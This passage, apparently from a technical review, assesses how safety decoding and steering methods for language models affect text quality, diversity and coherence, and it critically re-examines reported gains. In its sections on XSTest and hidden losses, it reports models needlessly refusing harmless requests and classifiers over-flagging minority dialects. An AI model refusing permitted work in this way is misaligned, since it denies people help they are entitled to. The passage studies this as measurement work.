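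The penalty approximates the KL divergence of the whole response, which is hard to compute because changing one token affects everything after it. For each position, MISVO uses half the variance of the changes to the logits, weighted by the original probabilities. The penalty is therefore zero when all logits rise equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The estimate is accurate only for small changes. In the neighbour example, dividing the weight of "vermin" by ten gives an estimate of 0.34 bits, while the true divergence is 0.10 bits.

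Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with best-of-N and with AISP, another steering method, on 500 open-ended prompts. The table shows results for the smallest of four models. The drift column gives KL divergence relative to MISVO's, from a separate run on 100 prompts.

| Method | Reward | N-gram product | Embedding coherence | Relative drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 8.70 | 0.688 | 0.671 | not measured |
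| MISVO | 9.29 | 0.719 | 0.654 | 1 |
| AISP | 9.09 | 0.726 | 0.663 | 6.4 |

MISVO's scores for repetition and coherence were close to those of best-of-N on all four models. Removing its penalty made the same steering drift 3.4 times as far and slightly lowered the reward. But AISP drifted more than six times as far as MISVO and still scored slightly higher on both text measures. These scores therefore seem to be a poor guide to how far a method has moved the model, so similar scores are weak evidence that MISVO preserves the model's writing.

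The comparison has other limits as evidence of how much safety constraints reduce quality and variety. The rewards measured general preference or, in a second experiment, whether code worked. Best-of-N is itself an intervention, and Entesari and colleagues did not include a comparison with ordinary sampling or measure variety across responses.

### Losses that averages hide

A method can refuse many harmless requests and still do well on standard benchmarks, because few benchmark questions sound dangerous. XSTest checks for this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models on XSTest and on benchmarks of science questions, mathematics and coding. With Self-Reminder and RPO, two defences that add text to the prompt, models refused under 1% of benchmark questions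 on average. On XSTest, these defences raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points respectively, from 12.2% with no defence.

If 2% of a service's requests are harmless but sound dangerous, a 16-point rise in refusals of those requests adds only 0.3 points to the overall refusal rate. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found more needless refusals on XSTest than on ordinary requests. The rates depended on both the model and the defence, so a low rate on one model may not carry over to another. The defences tested act mainly on prompts or filter text, so the exact figures may not apply to decoding methods.

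Evidence from a method that steers generation itself is more encouraging but limited. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) describes a system that adds guidance when a classifier detects unsafe content. The system raised needless refusals on 250 safe XSTest prompts from 14.8% to 16.4%, which the paper calls a modest increase. The difference is four prompts, too few to tell whether the true increase is zero, small, or several percentage points.

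The count also depends on what qualifies as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of standard refusals. On 913 difficult harmless prompts, it reports refusal rates of 1.3% for Mistral 7B and 1.9% for its own safer model. This check could miss a response that starts to answer and then backs out, as CARE's corrected responses do. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* counts partial refusals separately, which better suits methods that intervene midway through a response.

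Refusals and corrections also tend to sound alike. In CARE, each introspection starts with the same apology, and that phrase accounts for much of the method's effect on safety. Inserting it after a rollback, with no instruction to reflect, reduced harmful responses from 10.06% to 6.09%. A different opening, "...wait", worked about as well, so an operator could rotate several phrases to restore some variety. Hu and colleagues did not measure diversity across responses.

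Stock refusal phrases may affect whether a model answers harmless requests, as well as its style. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the responses used in safety training into a refusal statement and the reasons for refusing, and finds that the statement contributes substantially to needless refusals. The finding concerns training, but it gives evaluators a reason to test whether a decoding method that inserts a fixed apology also makes the model abandon harmless answers.

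Safety decoding may reduce quality and variety more for some people and subjects than for others. In 2021, Liu and colleagues warned that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or is written by members of racial minorities. They cited studies of older classifiers from 2018 to 2020, so the size of the bias in current guard models still needs to be measured. A decoder that relies on a biased classifier will reduce variety by blocking harmless sentences in a minority dialect more often and replacing them with more standard wording.

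False alarms accumulate over a response, so a small gap in error rates per token can become a large gap in the share of responses affected. If a classifier wrongly blocks one token in 1,000 in standard English and three in 1,000 in another dialect, and its errors are independent, it will interfere with about 10% of harmless 100-token responses in standard English and 26% in the other dialect.

Reweighting with an anti-expert can reduce coverage of some groups and topics, even without a classifier. If the name of a minority group is three times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, DExperts with α = 2 divides its weight by nine, even in a sentence about the group's history or cooking. Lu and colleagues contrasted GPT-2 with a version trained on hate speech and found less politically biased content in the resulting text. That change may be welcome, but it suggests that the contrast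 affects subject matter as well as toxicity. Evaluators can check for lost coverage by counting how often harmless responses mention each group or topic with and without the constraint.

### What predicts the cost

The frequency of intervention sets a ceiling on the damage, and most of the avoidable damage comes from false alarms. Let ε be the share of responses that would be unsafe, a the rate of false alarms on safe responses, and d the share of unsafe responses that the detector catches. If an intervention costs L_safe points of quality on a safe response and L_unsafe on an unsafe one, the average loss is

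(1 − ε) a L_safe + ε d L_unsafe

Test sets full of provocative prompts understate the share of interventions that are needless in ordinary use. If a detector catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, 29% of its interventions are needless when 12% of responses are unsafe, roughly the rate in CARE's pilot study. When 1% are unsafe, 85% are needless. A selective method can therefore look precise on BeaverTails but intervene mostly on harmless text in ordinary use.

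The cost of each intervention depends on its strength and on how much text it covers. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of a method that combines rollback with contrastive decoding. One changed only the 40-token buffer and kept checking, while the other continued the contrastive subtraction to the end of the response.

| Strength α | Harmful, buffer only | Quality, buffer only | Harmful, rest of response | Quality, rest of response |
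|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 58.3 | 10.72% | 57.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.17% | 57.7 | 9.53% | 57.8 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 54.5 | 9.57% | 51.0 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 49.6 | 3.54% | 45.4 |

Up to α = 0.5, quality barely changed and safety improved little. Most of the safety gain and the quality loss came above that point, where covering more text also began to lower quality. Averaging over strengths or testing only one mild setting would hide this pattern.

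Errors in the detector's score V affect exponential tilting and thresholding differently. Under tilting with weights e^{λV}, every error in V changes the distribution. Einbinder and colleagues show that errors of up to η can move it by as much as tanh(λη/2) in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. With λ = 10 and η = 0.1, that is 46 percentage points. With a threshold, only errors that move a token across it matter, so thresholding is more robust than tilting when most scores are far from the threshold and can be less robust when many are close.

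Evaluations should also report the false-alarm rate by topic and dialect, because value-filtered decoding guarantees only an average rate over prompts like those used to set the threshold. If a tenth of safe responses were in one dialect, a filter could disturb half of those and no others and still meet a 5% limit.

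## Testing reported gains in diversity and coherence

A safety method sometimes scores higher on diversity or coherence than its rivals, or even the unconstrained model. The gain is real if the method improved the text in the way the score suggests, and a metric artifact if the score rose but the quality it is meant to measure did not. Some cases remain undecided because the comparison lacks an unconstrained baseline, a margin of error or a placebo.

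### BRT-Align and repetition

BRT-Align, the method that Karnik and Bansal introduce, tries to predict unsafe text several tokens ahead and steer the model away from it. The idea comes from reachability analysis, which control engineers use to find the states from which a vehicle can no longer avoid a crash. Here the state is the model's hidden state z at layer 20. A classifier trained on tweets gives the text so far an offensiveness score c between 0 and 1, and the safety margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c. A small network learns to predict the worst margin in the rest of the response:

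V(z_t) = min(ℓ_t, ℓ_{t+1}, …, ℓ_T)

If V is above a threshold α, BRT-Align does nothing. Otherwise it tries random vectors of length up to R and adds the one that gives the highest predicted V. A second version of the network learns only from the margin at the end of the response. The first version flags unsafe responses after 7 to 12 tokens on average, so an edit can still change most of the text.

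Karnik and Bansal compare BRT-Align with two other methods that edit hidden states. RE-Control follows the gradient of a learned value function. SaP, from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), learns a set of flat boundaries around the safe hidden states and moves states that fall outside them back inside. The main results cover only prompts that lead to unsafe responses without steering. These are the figures for Qwen2-1.5B.

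| Method | Safe responses | N-gram product | Embedding coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaP | 11.7% | 0.193 | 0.564 |
| RE-Control | 33.4% | 0.200 | 0.564 |
| BRT-Align, final margin | 84.7% | 0.339 | 0.482 |
| BRT-Align, worst margin | 84.8% | 0.355 | 0.466 |

The safety figures favour BRT-Align because the same classifier defines its margin and labels responses as safe or unsafe. Karnik and Bansal use "diversity" to mean the n-gram product, a measure of repetition within a response. On Llama2-7b, BRT-Align scores 0.19 to 0.20, against 0.16 to 0.17 for the competing methods. On the other three models, the competing methods already score 0.35 or more and BRT-Align has no advantage. Karnik and Bansal claim only that their method preserves diversity.

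This comparison has no row for the unsteered model. An appendix includes one, calculated on safe and unsafe prompts together from a single training run. The table below combines those n-gram products with the settings Karnik and Bansal chose. The fourth column gives α as a predicted offensiveness score, and the last gives R divided by the length of the longest hidden state at layer 20.

| Model | Unsteered | BRT-Align | Score that triggers an edit | Maximum edit |
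|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.333 | 0.383–0.402 | 0.2 | 125% |
| Llama2-7b | 0.201 | 0.203–0.204 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.5 | 37–46% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.645 | 0.641–0.644 | 0.4–0.5 | 102% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.482 | 0.455–0.456 | 0.4 | 28% |

Only Qwen2 improves noticeably on its own unsteered score. Its lead over SaP in the main results may be partly due to SaP itself, which lowers Qwen2's score on all prompts from 0.333 to 0.234. Chen and colleagues had used a multiple-choice test to check that SaP preserves a model's abilities, but such a test cannot reveal repetition in written responses.

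Most of Qwen2's improvement comes from responses that were already safe. Only 8% of its unsteered responses were unsafe. Even if all of these had risen from an n-gram product of zero to 0.355, the overall average would have gone up by about 0.03. It rose by 0.05 to 0.07, so BRT-Align must have edited many safe responses too.

The detector's error rates make this plausible. On Llama2-7b, it wrongly flagged 16% to 25% of safe responses. About 90% of that model's responses were safe, so 60% to 70% of all flags would be false alarms. The steering threshold for Qwen2 is even more sensitive, since a predicted offensiveness of 0.2 triggers an edit.

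The most likely explanation is that the edits break loops. Karnik and Bansal assume greedy decoding, which makes loops common, and an n-gram product of 0.333 is far below the 0.95 that Su and colleagues measured for human-written Wikipedia passages. If looping responses scored 0 and all others scored 0.9, Qwen2's average would mean that 63% of its responses loop without steering and 55% to 57% loop with it.

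Llama2-7b repeats itself even more than Qwen2 but barely improves, so repetition in the original output isn't enough to produce a gain. The size of the edits may explain the difference. An edit to Qwen2 can be longer than any hidden state at that layer, while an edit to Llama2-7b is limited to 4% of the length of the longest one. These comparisons are rough, because the longest hidden state may be much longer than a typical one. Edits to Falcon-7B can also be large, but its responses contain less repetition to remove.

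Frequent intervention alone does not break repetitive loops either. SaP flagged more than 99% of Llama2-7b's safe responses, yet the model's n-gram product on all prompts was 0.202 with SaP and 0.201 without it. The explanation that best fits the results is that diversity rises when SaP makes large, frequent edits to a repetitive model, but this remains a hypothesis because the comparison covers five models and several settings vary together.

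Karnik and Bansal may have chosen their settings in a way that favored loop-breaking. For each version of BRT-Align on Qwen2, they tried 20 combinations of α and R and kept the one with the highest sum of safety, coherence and "diversity". A 0.1 rise in the n-gram product counts as much as a ten-point rise in the percentage of safe responses. They calculated this sum on the BeaverTails test set, which is also one of the three datasets in the final results. They left SaP at its default settings. Steered responses may also have been shorter, which would raise the n-gram product, but they do not report lengths.

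Embedding coherence drops for both good and bad reasons. In response to a prompt asking for advice on self-harm, the unsteered model generates the advice, while the steered model generates a question about why the person wants to do this. The question is a better response but moves away from the content of the prompt. In another example, the steered output correctly states that the Holocaust happened but also contains the meaningless phrase "got in the 1990s". Steering also led Llama2-7b to generate a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* measures similarity to the prompt for this reason and treats a very low score as a sign of trivial or unrelated text.

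On all prompts, Qwen2's coherence falls from 0.545 to between 0.518 and 0.525. If only the unsafe 8% of responses had changed, their coherence would have had to fall by 0.25 to 0.34, about three times the gap between BRT-Align and its rivals on unsafe prompts. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from safe responses, where moving away from the prompt is harder to justify.

The reduction in Qwen2's repetition is probably real, because the gap in the main results is more than ten times the standard deviation across five training runs. Karnik and Bansal did not measure variety across responses, so the reduction does not show a gain in diversity. They also did not run a placebo test, so it is unclear whether the safety signal contributed to the reduction.

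Ashrafi and colleagues use the same two text scores to test Pref-CTRL, which trains RE-Control's value function on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Across two models and two datasets, the full method changed "diversity" by −0.02 to +0.01 and coherence by 0 to +0.01 compared with RE-Control, and they call the results similar. RE-Control's n-gram products were already 0.72 to 0.87, so there was less repetition to remove. This comparison also lacks an unsteered model, but it gives no sign of a side benefit.

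### A small rise in judged coherence

Cardei and colleagues' method, Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD), adjusts a diffusion model's draft until a toxicity classifier accepts it. They tested it on 1,000 samples, using prompts that were toxic but fluent. An LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave each continuation a single score from 0 to 100 for fluency and coherence together.

| System | Judged coherence | Mean perplexity | Median perplexity |
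|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 20.02 | 46.7 | 39.8 |
| CDD, toxicity limit 0.75 | 20.88 | 54.9 | 43.5 |
| CDD, toxicity limit 0.50 | 20.30 | 59.4 | 44.2 |
| CDD, toxicity limit 0.25 | 20.16 | 61.6 | 45.4 |

Cardei and colleagues report these rises as gains of 0.7% to 4.3%, but all are under one point on a 100-point scale. They give no margin of error for the judge's scores. An appendix makes a rough estimate possible, because it lists scores for 36 combinations of settings, each tested on the same 200 samples. The scores range from 18.59 to 20.57, with a standard deviation of 0.46. If chance caused all of this variation, the standard error of the difference between two systems tested on 1,000 samples each would be

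√2 × 0.46 × √(200/1000) ≈ 0.29

The 95% margin of error is then about ±0.57. The gains of 0.14 and 0.28 fall well inside it, but the gain of 0.86 exceeds it.

Even the largest gain is doubtful, because the score depends heavily on the sample. Cardei and colleagues chose the combination of settings with the lowest average perplexity for the main experiment, where its judged coherence was 20.16 to 20.88. In the 200-sample test, the same combination scored 18.59, the lowest of all 36. The difference between the two tests is larger than any of the reported gains. Only 9 of the 36 combinations in the 200-sample test beat the unconstrained model's 20.02. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the unconstrained score comes from the full experiment and the 200 samples may have been harder.

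The gain of 0.86 could also be real even if no individual text improved. At the mildest limit, 17.2% of unconstrained texts were too toxic. If these scored 5 points lower than the rest, removing them under exact conditioning would raise the average by 0.86, since 0.172 × 5 = 0.86. Toxic text may be less coherent, or the judge may give it a lower score for being toxic. Evaluators could test this without generating new text by averaging the judge's scores over the 83% of unconstrained texts that already pass. If that average is 20.88 or higher, CDD has done no better than rejection sampling would have.

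The text appears to have got worse, since its mean perplexity rose by 17% to 32%. The median rose by only 9% to 14%, so a minority of very unusual texts caused much of the increase in the mean. Avoiding toxicity need not raise perplexity this much. At the strictest limit, 32% of unconstrained texts fail. If the original model did the scoring, selecting safe responses by exact conditioning would by itself add only about 0.4% to the perplexity of a 100-token text.

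The baseline may also be so low that the score would not fall much further even if the constraints damaged the text. GPT-2, a model of similar size that writes from left to right, scored 42.68 with the same judge. PPLM, a method that edits GPT-2's internal state to reduce toxicity, lowered this to 18.88. The unconstrained diffusion model's text already scores about as badly as GPT-2's did after this severe damage. The two smaller gains cannot be distinguished from noise, and it is unclear whether the largest is real.

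CDD raised coherence much more on a task unrelated to safety, writing a sentence with a given word in a given position, such as third from last. The unconstrained model succeeded 2.5% of the time and scored 34.8 for coherence, this time with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. With CDD, every sentence followed the rule and the score was 65.1. The constraint excludes nearly all of the model's usual output, so a change of 30 points is mathematically possible. But perplexity worsened from 21.9 to 26.6. It isn't obvious why forcing one word into place should nearly double coherence, and Cardei and colleagues do not explain it.

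The same judge scored answers to questions about how many times a letter appears in a word. Without constraints, 54.5% of answers were wrong and the average coherence score was 61.2. CDD made every answer correct, but the score fell slightly to 60.4. The coherence score evidently did not reflect correctness here.

### Molecules and duplicates

CDD's clearest gain in variety comes from a constraint that bans duplicates. Cardei and colleagues trained a diffusion model to write molecules as strings of symbols. When a draft matches a molecule in a database of known ones, CDD looks for the change that loses the least probability and produces a string not in the database. The loss from changing a symbol is the gap between the new symbol's probability and that of the model's first choice. CDD then adds the new string to the database, so it cannot produce the same one twice.

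With the constraint, the number of valid new molecules rose 48%, from 345 to 511. Drug-likeness, scored from 0 to 1, barely fell, from 0.46 to 0.45. Unlike the n-gram product, the molecule count directly measures what it is meant to, because a string is either in the database or not.

The constraint also reduced the total number of valid molecules by 43%, from about 895 to 511. The first total is calculated from the 345 new molecules generated without the constraint, when 61.45% of valid molecules were already known. With the constraint, all 511 were new. CDD removed about 550 known molecules but added only 166 new valid ones, presumably because many of its changes produced strings that do not describe a possible molecule. A change may also replace only one atom, so the higher count of new molecules doesn't show that they cover a wider range of structures.

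The gain was larger when the models repeated known molecules more often. Cardei and colleagues also tested models steered towards drug-like molecules, and 70% to 94% of these models' valid outputs were already known. With two kinds of steering, CDD produced 161% and 203% more new molecules than the best alternative method. This fits the entropy condition, under which diversity is most likely to rise when the forbidden outputs are common and concentrated.

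Another constraint excluded molecules that would be hard to make in a laboratory. It improved a different quality, raising average drug-likeness from 0.47 to between 0.58 and 0.63, depending on the limit. At the loosest limit, the number of valid molecules also rose slightly, from 895 to 938. A separate program checked the constraint, so CDD was not just producing molecules that its guiding model accepted. The improvement looks real, but its cause is unclear. The loosest limit excluded 37.8% of the unconstrained model's valid molecules. If removing these were the only change, they would have to score 0.29 lower than the rest on average to explain the rise to 0.58. That gap is large on a scale from 0 to 1, so CDD probably altered acceptable molecules as well.

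*Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) combines the ban on known molecules with a safety constraint that excludes five kinds of molecular fragment associated with toxicity. The system produced over 3.5 times as many new, valid and non-toxic molecules as the leading diffusion models. Some increase was to be expected, because the system enforces two of those three properties, novelty and non-toxicity. The result does not show that the toxicity filters add variety, because the ban on known molecules could account for all of the new ones.

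### Banning overused phrases

A model can avoid repetition within each story but use the same phrases in story after story. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing 2,000 stories by Gemma 3 12B with human writing. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often in the model's stories as in the human writing. In another test, a Mistral model used the phrase "eyes never leaving" 102 times in responses to 96 prompts.

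Their sampler bans such phrases during decoding. It waits until a banned phrase appears in full, goes back to the phrase's first token and multiplies that token's probability by

10^(−10s)

where s sets the strength of the ban. It then draws again, using min-p to exclude unlikely alternatives. At s = 1 the ban is effectively absolute. At lower strengths, the phrase can still appear when the model has no good alternative.

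Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list of banned phrases. In an example from Paech and colleagues, the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and its next choice, "mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the weight of "tapestry" drops to 0.0099, still about 20 times that of "mural". Min-p then discards "mural", and the essay can discuss tapestries. With s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them. A safety method could use the same approach to reduce false alarms, but only for words that are sometimes acceptable.

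Paech and colleagues also tested token banning, which permanently blocks the first token of each phrase. If the model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". GPT-5 rated 1,000 stories per method on six criteria, including coherence, grammar and repetition. The unconstrained model scored 67.8 out of 100. With 8,000 banned patterns, token banning reduced the score to 28, while the sampler eliminated the patterns and scored slightly above the unconstrained model. Both methods used the same list of patterns, so most of the damage came from how token banning enforced it.

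The evidence that the sampler slightly improves quality is weaker than the evidence that it does no serious harm. The judge rated one story at a time, so its scores could not reflect how well the sampler avoids phrases that recur across stories. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human raters. The sampler also reduces the amount of text generated per second, by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

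The ban removes the listed phrases, but other phrases may become overused in their place. If a model names half its heroines Elara, banning that name under exact conditioning leaves the relative probabilities of the other names unchanged, so the second most common name becomes the most common. Paech and colleagues' software runs at least two rounds of generation, and according to a note in its configuration file, further rounds catch overused phrases that emerge after the first bans. Evaluators could check whether phrases outside the list become more common.

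A standard index of lexical diversity may not show the benefit of removing overused phrases. The index averages several measures of how many different words a text contains. Replacing "Elara" with "Nadia" throughout a story leaves that number unchanged, even if it makes a collection of stories more varied. Paech and colleagues also trained models to avoid the banned phrases, using the sampler's replacements as examples. Depending on the length of the list, the trained Gemma model used 83% to 92% fewer banned phrases, while its lexical diversity was 95% to 101% of the original model's. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, removed 81% to 82% of the phrases but cut the index to between 74% and 91% of the original model's. The effect on lexical diversity can thus depend on how much the method changes the rest of the text.

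Paech and colleagues did not test their method on toxic text, but if a model often used a few stock insults, banning them could increase variety in the same way.

### Verdicts on the reported gains

The table gives a verdict on each result, including some that the researchers did not present as gains. "CDD" refers to Constrained Discrete Diffusion.

| Method and measure | Result | Likeliest explanation | Verdict |
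|---|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align on Qwen2, n-gram product | 0.33 to 0.38–0.40 | Large edits break loops, mostly in safe responses | Real drop in repetition; an artifact if read as diversity across responses |
| BRT-Align on four other models, n-gram product | Changes of −0.03 to +0.003 | Edits too small, or few loops to break | No gain |
| Pref-CTRL, n-gram product and coherence | Within 0.02 of RE-Control | Chance or rounding | No gain |
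| CDD for toxicity, stricter limits, judged coherence | Up 0.14 and 0.28 points | Chance | No detectable gain |
| CDD for toxicity, mildest limit, judged coherence | Up 0.86 points | Removal of low-scoring toxic text, or a favourable sample | Undecided |
| CDD for word position, judged coherence | 34.8 to 65.1 | Unknown | Undecided |
| CDD for ease of synthesis, drug-likeness | 0.47 to 0.58–0.63 | Removal of poor molecules and changes to others | Probably real |
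| CDD for novelty, valid new molecules | 345 to 511 | The constraint bans duplicates | Real, but with fewer valid molecules in total |
| Novelty rule with toxicity filters, acceptable new molecules | More than 3.5 times as many | Mainly the novelty rule | Real for the combined system; undecided for the toxicity filters |
| Antislop sampler, judged quality | Slightly above the unconstrained model | Better wording, or chance | Undecided |
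| Antislop sampler, overused phrases | All banned patterns removed | The constraint bans them | Real for the listed phrases; undecided for overall variety |
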